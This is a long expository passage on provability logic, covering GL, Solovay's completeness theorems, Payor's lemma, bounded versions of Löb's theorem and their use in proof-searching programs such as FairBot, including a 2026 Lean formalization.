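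Remarkably, the other direction means that GL's short list of axioms yields every general law of provability that can be written with boxes and proved in PA. For example, GL does not prove □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q), so there must be sentences p and q for which PA doesn't prove it either. Gödel's sentence G and its negation are such a pair. PA proves "G or not G", but it doesn't prove that one of the two has a proof.

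*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states a stronger form of the theorem, in which a single reading works for every formula that GL does not prove. GL is also decidable, as *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) notes, so a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, but no program can do this for PA.

Solovay also proved a second theorem: the formulas that are *true* under every reading, whether or not PA proves them, are exactly the theorems of GLS. The axioms of GLS are all the theorems of GL plus every instance of □p → p, and its only rule is modus ponens. It cannot include necessitation, for the reason just given. Readers who argued about Slepnev's puzzle from the reliability of PA were in effect reasoning in GLS, but a program that searches for proofs in PA can use only GL.

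### The fixed-point theorem

"A returns 1" satisfies the equation p ↔ □p, and Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. In both, p occurs on the right only inside a box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in the 1970s that all equations of this kind have a solution without self-reference. If p occurs in F(p) only inside boxes, there is a formula H, which does not contain p, such that

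GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H).

The solution is also unique, meaning that if PA proves both S ↔ F(S) and T ↔ F(T), it also proves S ↔ T. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this to show that what certain programs do depends only on their equations. Rewriting program A in another language, with another way of coding proofs as numbers, would not change the result as long as PA proves the same equation.

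Without the restriction to boxes, an equation may have many solutions or none, since every sentence satisfies p ↔ p and no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p. A program that acts only on the proofs it finds meets the restriction, because its output appears in its equation only inside claims about provability.

If p occurs within a single box, we can find H quickly by replacing the whole boxed part with ⊤, simplifying, and putting the result in place of p inside the original box. For p ↔ ¬□p, replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, so H is ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

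The same recipe explains the odd auxiliary sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, which satisfied ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Replacing □ψ with ⊤ leaves ⊤ → φ, which is equivalent to φ, so H is □φ → φ. This means ψ is provably equivalent to the theorem's hypothesis.

### A chain of worlds

For equations with no letters except those they define, there is a more mechanical method, which also copes with several boxes and several programs at once. Picture a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with 0 at the bottom. Each formula is true or false at each world, by these rules:

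1. At world 0, every formula of the form □φ is true.
2. At a higher world, □φ is true if φ is true at *every* lower world, and false otherwise.
3. The connectives work as usual within each world.

Since p occurs only inside boxes, its value at each world is completely determined by its values at lower worlds. You can therefore fill in the values from the bottom up, so each equation has exactly one solution on the chain.

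For p ↔ ¬□p, rule 1 makes □p true at world 0, so p is false there. Every higher world has world 0 below it, so □p is false and p is true at worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same values, in agreement with the recipe.

Each world represents a situation that PA cannot rule out. At world 0, □⊥ is true, so PA proves a contradiction and therefore everything, which gives rule 1. This □⊥ is the false but consistent assumption added to PA as an axiom earlier. At world 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. At world 2, □□⊥ is false and □□□⊥ is true. If PA is sound, none of these worlds is the real one, because □⊥, □□⊥ and all the longer versions are false. A formula's real value is therefore the value it keeps at all sufficiently high worlds.

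The truth values always settle. Once a boxed formula becomes false at some world, it stays false at all higher ones, so each box changes value at most once. With k different boxed formulas, nothing changes after world k.

PA proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every world. If the formula is false at some low worlds and true from world n upward, proving it requires axioms beyond those of PA. Barasz and colleagues define PA+1 as PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 as PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each added axiom removes the lowest remaining world, so PA+1 excludes world 0 and PA+2 excludes worlds 0 and 1.

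### What the programs return

A real program that searches without a limit never reaches the line for a failed search, because the search never ends. The calculation therefore applies to idealised programs, which move on to the next line if no proof of any length exists. With that understood, here are the results for four programs:

| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
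| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |
| p₁ ↔ □p₁ | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p₂ ↔ ¬□p₁ ∧ □p₂ | false | false | false | ⊥ |

The equation p ↔ □p describes program A, where p is the statement "A returns 1". The table's row for p shows that p is true at every world, and this replaces the whole of Löb's argument. So A returns 1, and PA proves that it does.

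The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes a contrary program, which returns 0 if there is a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 1. The sentence p is false at world 0 and true at every later world, so the program returns 1. PA can't prove this because p is false at world 0, but PA+1 can. The bounded version of the program gives a limit on how short a PA proof that a search fails can be.

The equation p ↔ □¬p describes a program that returns 1 if there is a proof that it *doesn't* return 1, and otherwise returns 0. The program returns 0, but PA proves neither that it returns 1 nor that it doesn't. PA+1 proves that it doesn't.

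The last two rows describe one program, which looks first for a proof that it returns 1 and then for a proof that it returns 2. The sentence p₁ is "this program returns 1" and p₂ is "this program returns 2". At world 0 both □p₁ and □p₂ are true, but the program takes its first line and returns 1, so p₂ is false there. At every higher world, p₁ is true at all the worlds below, so □p₁ is true and the program returns 1 again. PA therefore proves that the program returns 1 and that it does not return 2.

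World 0 is also where the attempted argument for 2 breaks down, because □p₁ and □p₂ are both true there.

The low worlds matter even for searches with no self-reference. Suppose Z always returns 0, and a second program returns 1 if PA proves that Z returns 1. The second program returns 1 exactly if □⊥, which has the values true, false, false. Its search fails, but proving this requires PA+1. If it instead searches for a proof that PA proves that Z returns 1, its formula is □□⊥, which has the values true, true, false, and proving that the search fails requires PA+2.

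This surprises people. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post that solves such problems using Kripke frames (arrangements of worlds), reports that one of the programs unexpectedly needed an assumption of consistency in a match that looked trivial.

All of this can be worked out with a few rows of true and false values, instead of a proof search that no computer could finish. The LessWrong post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a program by Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff that works out what two reasonably simple programs of this type do when each examines the other.

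### Why the worlds match arithmetic

Löb's axiom is true at every world in the chain because no world is below itself, anything below a lower world is also below the higher one, and every descent ends. Suppose □p is false at some world w. Then p is false somewhere below w. Let v be the lowest such world. Since p is true at every world below v, □p is true at v, but p is false there. Hence □p → p is false at v, and □(□p → p) is false at w. So wherever □(□p → p) is true, □p is also true.

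If a formula has no free letters, its truth at a world depends only on the world's height, so a chain of worlds is enough. A formula with free letters may need worlds that branch like a tree, because a letter can have different values at two worlds of the same height. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) states that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite arrangement with the features above.

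Solovay used another self-referring procedure to get from worlds to sentences of arithmetic. If GL does not prove F, there is a finite arrangement of worlds in which F is false at some world. Solovay added one extra world above all the others, and the procedure starts there. It goes through all proofs in PA in order, and whenever it finds a proof that it will not end up at some world below its present position, it moves to that world. The diagonal lemma allows the procedure to refer to its own final position.

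Each letter p now stands for the sentence "the procedure ends up at one of the worlds where p is true". Solovay showed that PA proves enough about these sentences for them to copy the arrangement, so PA does not prove F under this reading. If PA is sound, the procedure never moves. Its last move would take it to a world where it then stayed, but it makes a move only after finding a proof that it won't stay at the new world. PA cannot prove that the procedure never moves, so it is consistent with PA that the procedure ends up at any one of the worlds.

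For about forty years, every known proof of the theorem used this self-referring procedure. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) avoids it, and its author knew of no earlier proof that did. Computers have since checked both parts of the result. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* covers the link between GL and worlds, and the FormalizedFormalLogic project, which includes Saitou and Noguchi's work on the incompleteness theorems, has a Lean proof of Solovay's link to arithmetic.

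### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the auxiliary sentence ψ, which is unrelated to the program under study. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell conjectured in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that one could prove the theorem without ψ by constructing a proof that refers to itself. James Payor found a related result that avoids ψ by changing the hypothesis instead. Critch published it in the post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

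Payor's lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof has six lines:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | Logic, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | x | Modus ponens, from 5 and 3 |

The proof uses neither inner necessitation nor Löb's axiom, so it works for any box that satisfies necessitation and distribution, including many that have little to do with proofs.

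The lemma fits a slight variation on program A:

```
if proves("if PA proves that this program returns 1, then it returns 1"):
    return 1
return 0
```

Let x be "this program returns 1". The program looks for a proof of □x → x, whereas A looks for a proof of x. PA can prove from the code that if a proof of □x → x exists, the program returns 1, which is the hypothesis at line 3. So the program returns 1. Critch applies this check to a group of programs, each of which cooperates only after proving that if everyone's cooperation is provable, then everyone cooperates.

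Program A's code supplies only □x → x, which is line 4. That is enough for Löb's theorem, but the proof of Payor's lemma also needs line 3. Line 3 is a stronger hypothesis, and to use the lemma, the programmer has to write the program so that its code provides it.

Comparing the two programs on worlds shows why Payor's method saves work. Suppose that "A returns 1" were false at some world. Then it would be false at a lower world, at one lower still, and so on. This leads to a contradiction only because the descent has to end at a bottom world, where every box is true. Now suppose that x were false at some world for Payor's program. Then □(□x → x) is false there, so at some lower world v, □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world below v where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world below it. This argument reaches a contradiction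 after two steps down, whether or not the chain has a bottom. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* makes the same comparison for two programs that examine each other, and counts two worlds for Payor's method against four for the proof with an auxiliary sentence.

Critch says the new approach makes proofs roughly three times shorter, with about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the version of Löb's proof given earlier has 13 lines and proof budgets are measured in symbols rather than lines. However, counting lines may understate the difference, since a full proof in PA would have to justify inner necessitation for Löb's argument but not for Payor's.

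The lemma does not, at least in GL, give a program that behaves differently from A. Löb's axiom gives □(□x → x) → □x, and line 2 of Payor's proof gives the converse, so the two conditions are equivalent. Payor's program therefore satisfies x ↔ □x, which is A's equation. *Is there only one FairBot?* makes the corresponding point about FairBot, a program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent does. Rewriting FairBot with Payor's condition gives a program that is equivalent to the original in GL. The shorter proof is an advantage only when proof length matters, which it never does in GL.

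### What the calculation leaves out

In GL, a statement counts as provable even if its shortest proof has more symbols than there are atoms in the universe. A real program has to stop searching at some proof length and act on what it has found.

Barasz and colleagues start from programs that read one another's code, then define their agents as formulas of arithmetic, a change they themselves call a "bait-and-switch". They justify it by noting that versions of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length exist, so with suitable limits the results should carry over to real programs. A reader of *Is there only one FairBot?* would have preferred to start from programs written in a small language with a `prove` function that always halts, partly because the formulas leave unclear what happens when a program runs forever.

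The calculation also doesn't account for the order of proofs, because the box means only that a proof exists. GL therefore has no equation for the program that Slepnev found too hard, which returns the first number it finds a proof for.

The unbounded theory is nevertheless simple enough for a computer to check in detail. In 2026 A. M. Berns published *Formalized Agent Foundations*, a library in Lean. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the library's ModalAgents part as a formal version of the agents of Barasz and colleagues. ModalAgents uses unbounded provability, as the 2014 paper does, so it contains no proof lengths and no evaluator to run the programs. Duclaux and colleagues built a separate library to handle programs with budgets. In that library, the answers to some questions that GL settles with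 a row of truth values depend on how long a proof of consistency has to be.

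## Limits on proof length: the bounded form of Löb's theorem

When program A searches only proofs of at most k symbols, PA can prove from A's code that □ₖφ → φ, where φ is "A returns 1". This is weaker than □φ → φ, which PA proves when the search has no length limit.

Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* considers a FairBot that searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Its code guarantees that it cooperates if there is a proof of its cooperation within that limit, but Löb's theorem requires the same conditional for proofs of any length. Critch wondered whether the unlimited programs behaved strangely because they had infinite resources, since infinite things often have properties that no finite thing has.

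### Why the bounded premise is too weak

PA proves the bounded conditional for every sentence, true or false. For example, the sentence could be 0 = 1 and the limit 1000 symbols. If PA is consistent, no text within that limit proves 0 = 1. PA can verify this by checking every such text, so it refutes □₁₀₀₀(0 = 1). A conditional with a refuted "if" part is provable, so PA proves □₁₀₀₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If proving the bounded conditional were enough for Löb's theorem, PA would also prove 0 = 1.

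The conditional about A has a much shorter proof than the one for 0 = 1 described above, which has to check an astronomical number of texts. PA derives the conditional about A from a few lines of code, and the numeral for k is the only part of the derivation that grows with k.

One way to separate the two cases is to require a single proof that covers all budgets. For A, PA proves that for all k, if "A with budget k returns 1" has a proof of at most k symbols, then A with budget k returns 1. For 0 = 1, the corresponding statement is that no proof of any length ends in 0 = 1. This is the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove if it is consistent.

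No bounded theorem can hold for every budget. A proof of φ must end with φ, which contains the code of A. If the budget k is 50, no text that short can state that A returns 1, so A returns 0. At best, A returns 1 for all budgets above some threshold.

### Slepnev's twelve lines

In *AI cooperation in practice*, the wiki page, Slepnev handled the limits by hand. His program looks for a proof that it returns 1 and then tries 2 and 3, but only the first search matters here. He follows the proof of Löb's theorem and adds six limits, n₁ to n₆, all smaller than the program's budget k. Let φ be "this program returns 1" and ψ the auxiliary sentence. In the notation used here, his lines are:

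| Line | Statement | Reason, and what the limits must allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ₙ₁ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ₙ₆φ → φ | The program's code; n₆ is below k |
| 3 | ψ → (□ₙ₁ψ → φ) | Logic, from 1 |
| 4 | □ₙ₂(ψ → (□ₙ₁ψ → φ)) | n₂ covers the proof of line 3 |
| 5 | □ₙ₁ψ → □ₙ₃(□ₙ₁ψ → φ) | n₃ covers n₁ and n₂ together |
| 6 | □ₙ₁ψ → (□ₙ₄□ₙ₁ψ → □ₙ₅φ) | n₅ covers n₃ and n₄ together |
| 7 | □ₙ₁ψ → □ₙ₂□ₙ₁ψ | n₂ covers a proof that ψ has a proof |
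| 8 | □ₙ₁ψ → □ₙ₅φ | Logic, from 6 and 7; n₂ is below n₄ |
| 9 | □ₙ₁ψ → φ | Logic, from 2 and 8; n₅ is below n₆ |
| 10 | ψ | Logic, from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ₙ₁ψ | n₁ covers the proof of line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Logic, from 9 and 11 |

To see why the limits grow, suppose you have a proof of ψ with n₁ symbols. Joining it to the proof of line 3 gives a proof of □ₙ₁ψ → φ, which is longer than either. To get φ, you also need a proof of □ₙ₁ψ, which shows that the original text proves ψ. Checking a text inside PA generally takes more symbols than the text has, so n₂ must allow for this. Together, these steps give a proof of φ with at most n₅ symbols, which is short enough for the program to find.

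Line 11, by contrast, puts a lower bound on n₁. Lines 1 to 10 work even if n₁ is small, but together they amount to a proof of ψ, and line 11 requires that proof to have at most n₁ symbols, where n₁ is the limit that appears in ψ itself. Slepnev calls this the crucial step because it determines how large n₁ must be.

It's reasonable to worry that no suitable n₁ exists. The proof of line 10 mentions the limits and the program's source, which contains k. Increasing n₁ increases the other limits, which then take more symbols to write. This makes the proof longer, so it may need a still larger n₁. Everything also has to stay below k.

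The argument fails with PA's official numerals, because ψ contains the numeral for n₁, which alone has more than n₁ symbols. Binary numerals solve this problem. With them, the length of the proof of line 10 is a constant plus a multiple of log k (base 2), so n₁ needs to be only somewhat larger than log k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, log k is about 332. This leaves an enormous range between the smallest workable n₁ and k, and the limits n₂ to n₆ fit into it unless proving that a proof exists requires an extremely long proof.

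Slepnev requires a "suitably fast-growing" sequence that starts high enough, and assumes without doing this calculation that it fits below the budget. That was a safe assumption for his original budget of 3^^^^3, since a program can define that number in a few symbols.

The length of the whole proof, up to line 12, does not matter. Lines 8 and 11 show that PA proves □ₙ₅φ, the statement that φ has a proof of at most n₅ symbols. PA refutes every false statement of this bounded kind, so if PA is consistent, it proves only true ones. So φ does have a proof that short, and the program finds it.

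### Critch's parametric theorem

In his next post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch wrote that several people had told him they expected bounded programs to behave like unbounded ones. He had seen no satisfactory proof, and he was suspicious, since some things are hard to write up "because they're false". The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied the lengths of proofs of bounded consistency statements, but his results didn't quite apply to programs whose code refers to the lengths of proofs about them. Critch therefore proved a new version of Löb's theorem. The preprint appeared in 2016, and the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), appeared three years later.

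The theorem concerns a formula p(k) with one open place and a computable function f that grows fast enough. Suppose the system proves, as a single theorem about all k:

If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that the system proves, again as a single theorem, that p(k) holds for all k greater than k̂. For program A, p(k) is "A with budget k returns 1", and f(k) is k.

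Critch states the theorem for any extension of PA in which proofs are reasonably efficient. Two of his conditions, described earlier, are that a numeral for k takes about log k symbols and that a proof may introduce abbreviations. The third limits the length of a proof that a proof exists. If φ has a proof of *a* symbols, then □ₐφ must have a proof of at most e(*a*) symbols, where e is a fixed computable function called the proof expansion function. The system must also be able to prove this about itself, because the argument uses it inside the box, as a bounded form of inner necessitation. The function f grows fast enough if, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds e(c log k).

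### Following the lengths

In the argument for program A, let φ(k) be the statement "A with budget k returns 1". Let m = (log k)² be the limit on the length of proofs of the auxiliary sentence, and let h = e(m) be the number of symbols needed to prove that a proof of m symbols exists. The constant c may differ from line to line. Each numbered statement is a theorem about all k, or about all k above the bound given.

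1. ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → φ(k)), by the diagonal lemma with a parameter.
2. The sentence ψ(k) → (□ₘψ(k) → φ(k)) has a proof of at most c log k symbols, because line 1 has a single proof for all k.
3. □ₘψ(k) → □ₕ□ₘψ(k), by bounded inner necessitation.
4. □ₘψ(k) → □ₜφ(k), where t = m + h + c log k. The three terms are the lengths of a proof of ψ(k), a proof of □ₘψ(k) and the proof from line 2, which modus ponens combines.
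5. For all k above some number k₁, t is at most k, so □ₘψ(k) → □ₖφ(k).
6. □ₖφ(k) → φ(k), from A's code.
7. For all k above k₁, ψ(k). Lines 5 and 6 give □ₘψ(k) → φ(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k) by line 1.
8. For all k above some number k₂, □ₘψ(k). Line 7 has a single proof, of N symbols say. Applying it to a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with at most N + c log k symbols, and this is eventually less than m.
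9. For all k above both k₁ and k₂, φ(k), from lines 5, 6 and 8.

So m must be at least N + c log k, for the proof of ψ(k) to fit under its own limit, and small enough for m + e(m) + c log k to fit within the budget. We can take m to be (log k)², which eventually outgrows any multiple of log k but stays tiny compared with k. If k is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, m is a million, while k has 302 decimal digits.

Because one proof covers all budgets, N doesn't depend on k. Slepnev's method has a separate proof for each budget, and someone would have to check each time that n₁ is large enough. With Critch's method, once both inequalities hold for one budget, they hold for every larger one.

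The argument depends on e. If proving that a proof of *a* symbols exists took 2ᵃ symbols, then even the smaller choice m = 2 log k would give h = k², which is more than the budget. We would then need another argument for A, or its programmer would have to make it search much longer proofs than the theorem's parameter suggests.

Critch concluded that infinity is not to blame: FairBots with a large enough budget cooperate with their copies too.

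### Could the threshold be infinite?

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Patrick Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it applied to programs anyone could run, because PA has non-standard models. These are structures that satisfy every axiom of PA but contain, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. No set of axioms in PA's language can rule them out.

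Such a model also contains non-standard proofs. Stevens imagines a chain of statements a₀, a₁, a₂, …, where a₀ is an axiom and each statement implies the next. For any ordinary number K, the first K steps form a proof of the last statement reached. In a non-standard model, K can also be one of the extra numbers, so the model contains an object that satisfies PA's definition of a proof even though it would be infinitely long if written out.

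If the threshold k̂ were one of these extra numbers, the theorem would cover only budgets that are infinite from our point of view, and a FairBot with an ordinary budget might never find its proof. Stevens argued that the programmer could avoid this only by guaranteeing that the bot works within the standard model, which first-order logic offers no way to do.

The objection misplaces the threshold k̂. In Stevens's own statement of the theorem, "there is a k̂" stands outside the symbol ⊢, so it is a claim of ordinary mathematics about which proofs exist. The proof obtains k̂ by comparing functions whose constants are the lengths of actual texts. The theorem also states that the system proves a sentence about all k greater than k̂. That sentence must contain a numeral for k̂, and only ordinary numbers have numerals.

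Even a proof inside PA that some threshold exists would be enough for anyone who believes PA is sound, since the statement would then be true of the ordinary numbers. The bot compares finite texts with patterns and doesn't work within any model.

In their version, Duclaux and colleagues avoid the question by asserting in ordinary mathematics that there is a natural number k₂ such that ⊢ₖ φ(k) for every k greater than k₂. For each such k, a proof of φ(k) with at most k symbols therefore exists, and a program with budget k will find it. Stevens's worry remains only as a practical one, because a finite threshold can still be far too large for any computer.

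### The gap in the published proof

Non-standard numbers matter at line 5, however. The line is a theorem of PA only if PA proves that t is eventually at most k (or at most f(k), in the general theorem). It isn't enough for this to be true of all ordinary numbers, because PA cannot prove a sentence that fails in some non-standard model.

A contrived function f shows the problem. Let p(k) be the statement "no number below k codes a proof of 0 = 1", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. A program can compute f by checking every number below k. If PA is consistent, p(k) is true for every k, so f(k) always equals k and grows fast enough when e is, for example, a polynomial.

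PA proves the theorem's premise, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)". The premise holds trivially when p(k) is true. If p(k) is false, then f(k) is 0, and the premise still holds because no proof has 0 symbols. The theorem would then imply that PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. But this amounts to PA proving its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. A condition on how fast f actually grows is therefore too weak.

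This is very probably the gap that came to light in 2026. The Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check a list of open problems. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that the model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026. Levine doesn't spell out the gap, but he writes that the theorem requires "internal domination". This most naturally means that the system itself must prove that f eventually exceeds the combined length t, which it cannot do for the contrived f.

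Levine also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument", presumably the proof that two FairBots cooperate with this condition added. The problem is less serious for FairBot and program A than for the general theorem, because for them f(k) is just k. The system must still prove that e((log k)²), or a similar quantity, stays below k. It may be unable to prove this for an arbitrary computable function e, even if it is true. If e is a known polynomial, PA proves it easily. So the repair requires a specific proof system for which someone has worked out how long a proof that a proof exists has to be.

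### A concrete system, checked by computer

Earlier work on bounded programs had assumed some extension of PA with the right properties. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues defined a specific one, S. Its axioms are those of PA plus one about two new constants, which stand for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". The extra axiom states that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. They use this axiom in an argument about swapping the two actions, and Löb's theorem doesn't depend on it.

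A proof in S is a tree in which each node carries a finite set of formulas. Its length is the number of symbols at all the nodes, plus one for each node, plus the symbols of any term used as an example to prove that something exists. Each repetition of a long formula therefore adds all its symbols to the length again. Only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, and □ₖ is a search through code numbers below an explicit bound.

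Duclaux and colleagues code a program as a number by nesting pairs, where the pair of x and y is coded as (x + y)² + y. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so a deeply nested program has an enormous code number. Sentences of S refer to that number by a short expression that shows how to build it, with the budget k written in binary. The expression for a program with budget k then takes about log k symbols.

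Having fixed S, Duclaux and colleagues check the assumptions behind Critch's theorem. S can express every computable function because it extends PA, and its binary numerals are short by design. The assumption about abbreviations is unnecessary because the proof doesn't use them. The remaining assumption concerns the length of a proof that another proof exists. In 2022, Critch and his co-authors assumed that this length was linear, meaning at most a fixed multiple of the original proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then S has a proof of □φ, with the limit ℓ on the box, whose length is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. S can also prove this about itself, which the argument needs at line 3.

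The argument applies the sixteenth-power bound only to very short proofs. With m = (log k)², h is about (log k)³², ignoring constants. At k = 2²⁵⁶, a number of 78 digits, log k is 256 and h equals k, because 256³² = 2²⁵⁶. For every larger k, the budget exceeds h. At k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, h is about 10⁹⁶ and k is about 10³⁰¹. If h grew only linearly with m, the budget would exceed it for every k above 16, again ignoring constants. A threshold therefore exists under either bound, but this proof puts it much higher under the weaker one. Degree 16 is only an upper bound, and the true degree may be much lower.

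Duclaux and colleagues wrote all of this in Lean, in about 159,000 lines with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They built on Saitou and Noguchi's library. The first 23,000 lines or so define S and prove the bounded theorem assuming bounded inner necessitation. Proving that assumption took another 96,000 lines, about 60 per cent of the total. Inner necessitation was the tedious condition to prove even without length limits, and with them the proof must also account for how much length each step of checking a proof adds.

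An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), contained checked results about nine programs. According to Levine, it used a custom proof calculus. The November version uses a system based on PA instead, so its results concern the kind of proof search that Slepnev and Critch had in mind.

AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean source over about two months. The human authors designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step, so a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. The development leaves no step unproved and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three.

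The kernel can't check whether a definition captures what its author meant, though. If the definition of proof length left out some symbols, for example, the kernel would accept correct theorems about the wrong quantity. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the ten definitions on which all their results depend, including proof length, □ₖ and the rules for running a program. A sceptical reader needs to read only these ten, because the computer checks the other lines.

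### How large the threshold is

Nobody has calculated the threshold, even for S, because Duclaux and colleagues, like Saitou and Noguchi, use the completeness theorem to show that proofs exist without writing them out. A general statement about all budgets then has a proof of some fixed length N, but the theorem gives no estimate of N, so there is no way to tell when N + c log k drops below the limit. Their theorems therefore hold "for all sufficiently large k", but no specific k is yet known to be large enough.

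A programmer who can choose the program could avoid part of the overhead. A bounded version of Payor's program searches proofs of at most k symbols for a proof of □ⱼx → x, where x is "this program returns 1" and j is, say, half of k. If x has a proof of at most j symbols, adding a few lines turns it into a proof of □ⱼx → x. For large k, the new proof still has fewer than k symbols, so the search succeeds and the program returns 1.

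PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ⱼx → x in some fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k. Once k exceeds that length, the search finds the proof and the program returns 1. Payor's method doesn't need the function e because it doesn't use inner necessitation, the step in Löb's argument that adds the most to proof length. The fixed number still has to be calculated.

Levine poses an open problem about Löb's theorem itself: if a system proves □P → P in k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require, in terms of k and the length of P? The proof of the ordinary theorem gives a first estimate. It derives an auxiliary sentence ψ using the given proof of □P → P and further steps whose length depends only on P. Necessitation then turns the proof of ψ into a proof of □ψ, which can be much longer. If this increase is polynomial and sentences are coded efficiently,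 the whole proof has polynomial length. This estimate doesn't give the constants or show that no shorter proof is possible.

Levine wants explicit constants for one standard system, which would turn the theorem from a statement of possibility "into a budget". This could begin with establishing internal domination for a specific system and coding, and then calculating a threshold above which two copies of FairBot cooperate. He also suggests an experiment that requires no new theory. Researchers would write a bounded proof search in a weak system, give it two small programs, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions.

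## Why a program cannot cheaply prove that its own search will fail

If its budget k is large enough, program A finds a proof of its own success that is at most k symbols long. A failed search also has a proof of its failure, called a *failure certificate*, but this proof may be much longer than k symbols. The certificate proves ¬□ₖφ, which means that no proof of φ has at most k symbols. It always exists because all texts of at most k symbols can be checked within PA.

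A failure certificate for φ is different from a proof of ¬φ. The search may fail because φ is false, or because φ is true and its shortest proof is too long.

### A program that contradicts its own proof

To show that some failure certificates cannot fit within the budget, Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot. Written in the style of program A, it is:

```
if proves("this program returns 0", k): return 1
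return 0
```

Let ν be "AntiBot returns 0". PA proves ν ↔ ¬□ₖν from the code. If PA is consistent, the rest follows:

1. Suppose ν has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. AntiBot tries every text of that length, so it finds a proof of ν and returns 1.
3. PA has then proved something false about the output of a program that halts, which a consistent PA never does.
4. So ν has no proof of at most k symbols. The search fails and AntiBot returns 0.
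5. This makes ν true. Because AntiBot halts, PA proves ν, if only by tracing the whole run, but every proof of ν has more than k symbols.

A certificate that AntiBot's search fails would be a proof of ¬□ₖν, and adding a few lines about the code would turn it into a proof of ν. The certificate must therefore be longer than k symbols minus the length of those lines.

So a failed search does not always have a certificate within its own budget. But AntiBot is a special case, because it is written to do the opposite of what it proves it will do. The argument does not apply to a search for a proof of 0 = 1, whose certificate could in principle be much shorter than k.

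### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", or ¬□ₙ⊥. If PA is consistent, then for each n it proves Con(n) by a finite check.

Any failure certificate leads to a proof of one of these sentences. A contradiction implies everything, so a few extra lines would turn a proof of a contradiction into a proof of φ. Let c be the number of symbols in those lines. If φ has no proof of at most k symbols, then no contradiction has a proof of at most k − c symbols. When φ is about a program with budget k, c is only about log k. PA can verify this reasoning, so a short failure certificate gives a short proof of Con(n) for some n just below k.

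The converse holds when PA has a short refutation of φ, as it does for 0 = 1. Any proof of φ that the search found would combine with the refutation to give a contradiction, so Con(n), for some n just above k, implies that the search fails. Proving that such a search fails therefore takes about as much work as proving Con(n) for n near k.

### How short a proof of Con(n) can be

Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive number that depends on the system. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the argument adapts Gödel's proof, using a sentence that means "I do not have a proof of length at most n".

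AntiBot's ν is provably equivalent to a sentence of this kind, so we can use it to see where the exponent comes from. Suppose again that ν has a proof of at most k symbols. By the bounded form of inner necessitation, PA has a proof of at most e(k) symbols that this proof exists. From that and AntiBot's code, PA can prove that AntiBot returns 1. Combining this with the proof of ν gives a proof of a contradiction in at most n symbols, where n is e(k) + k plus a multiple of log k.

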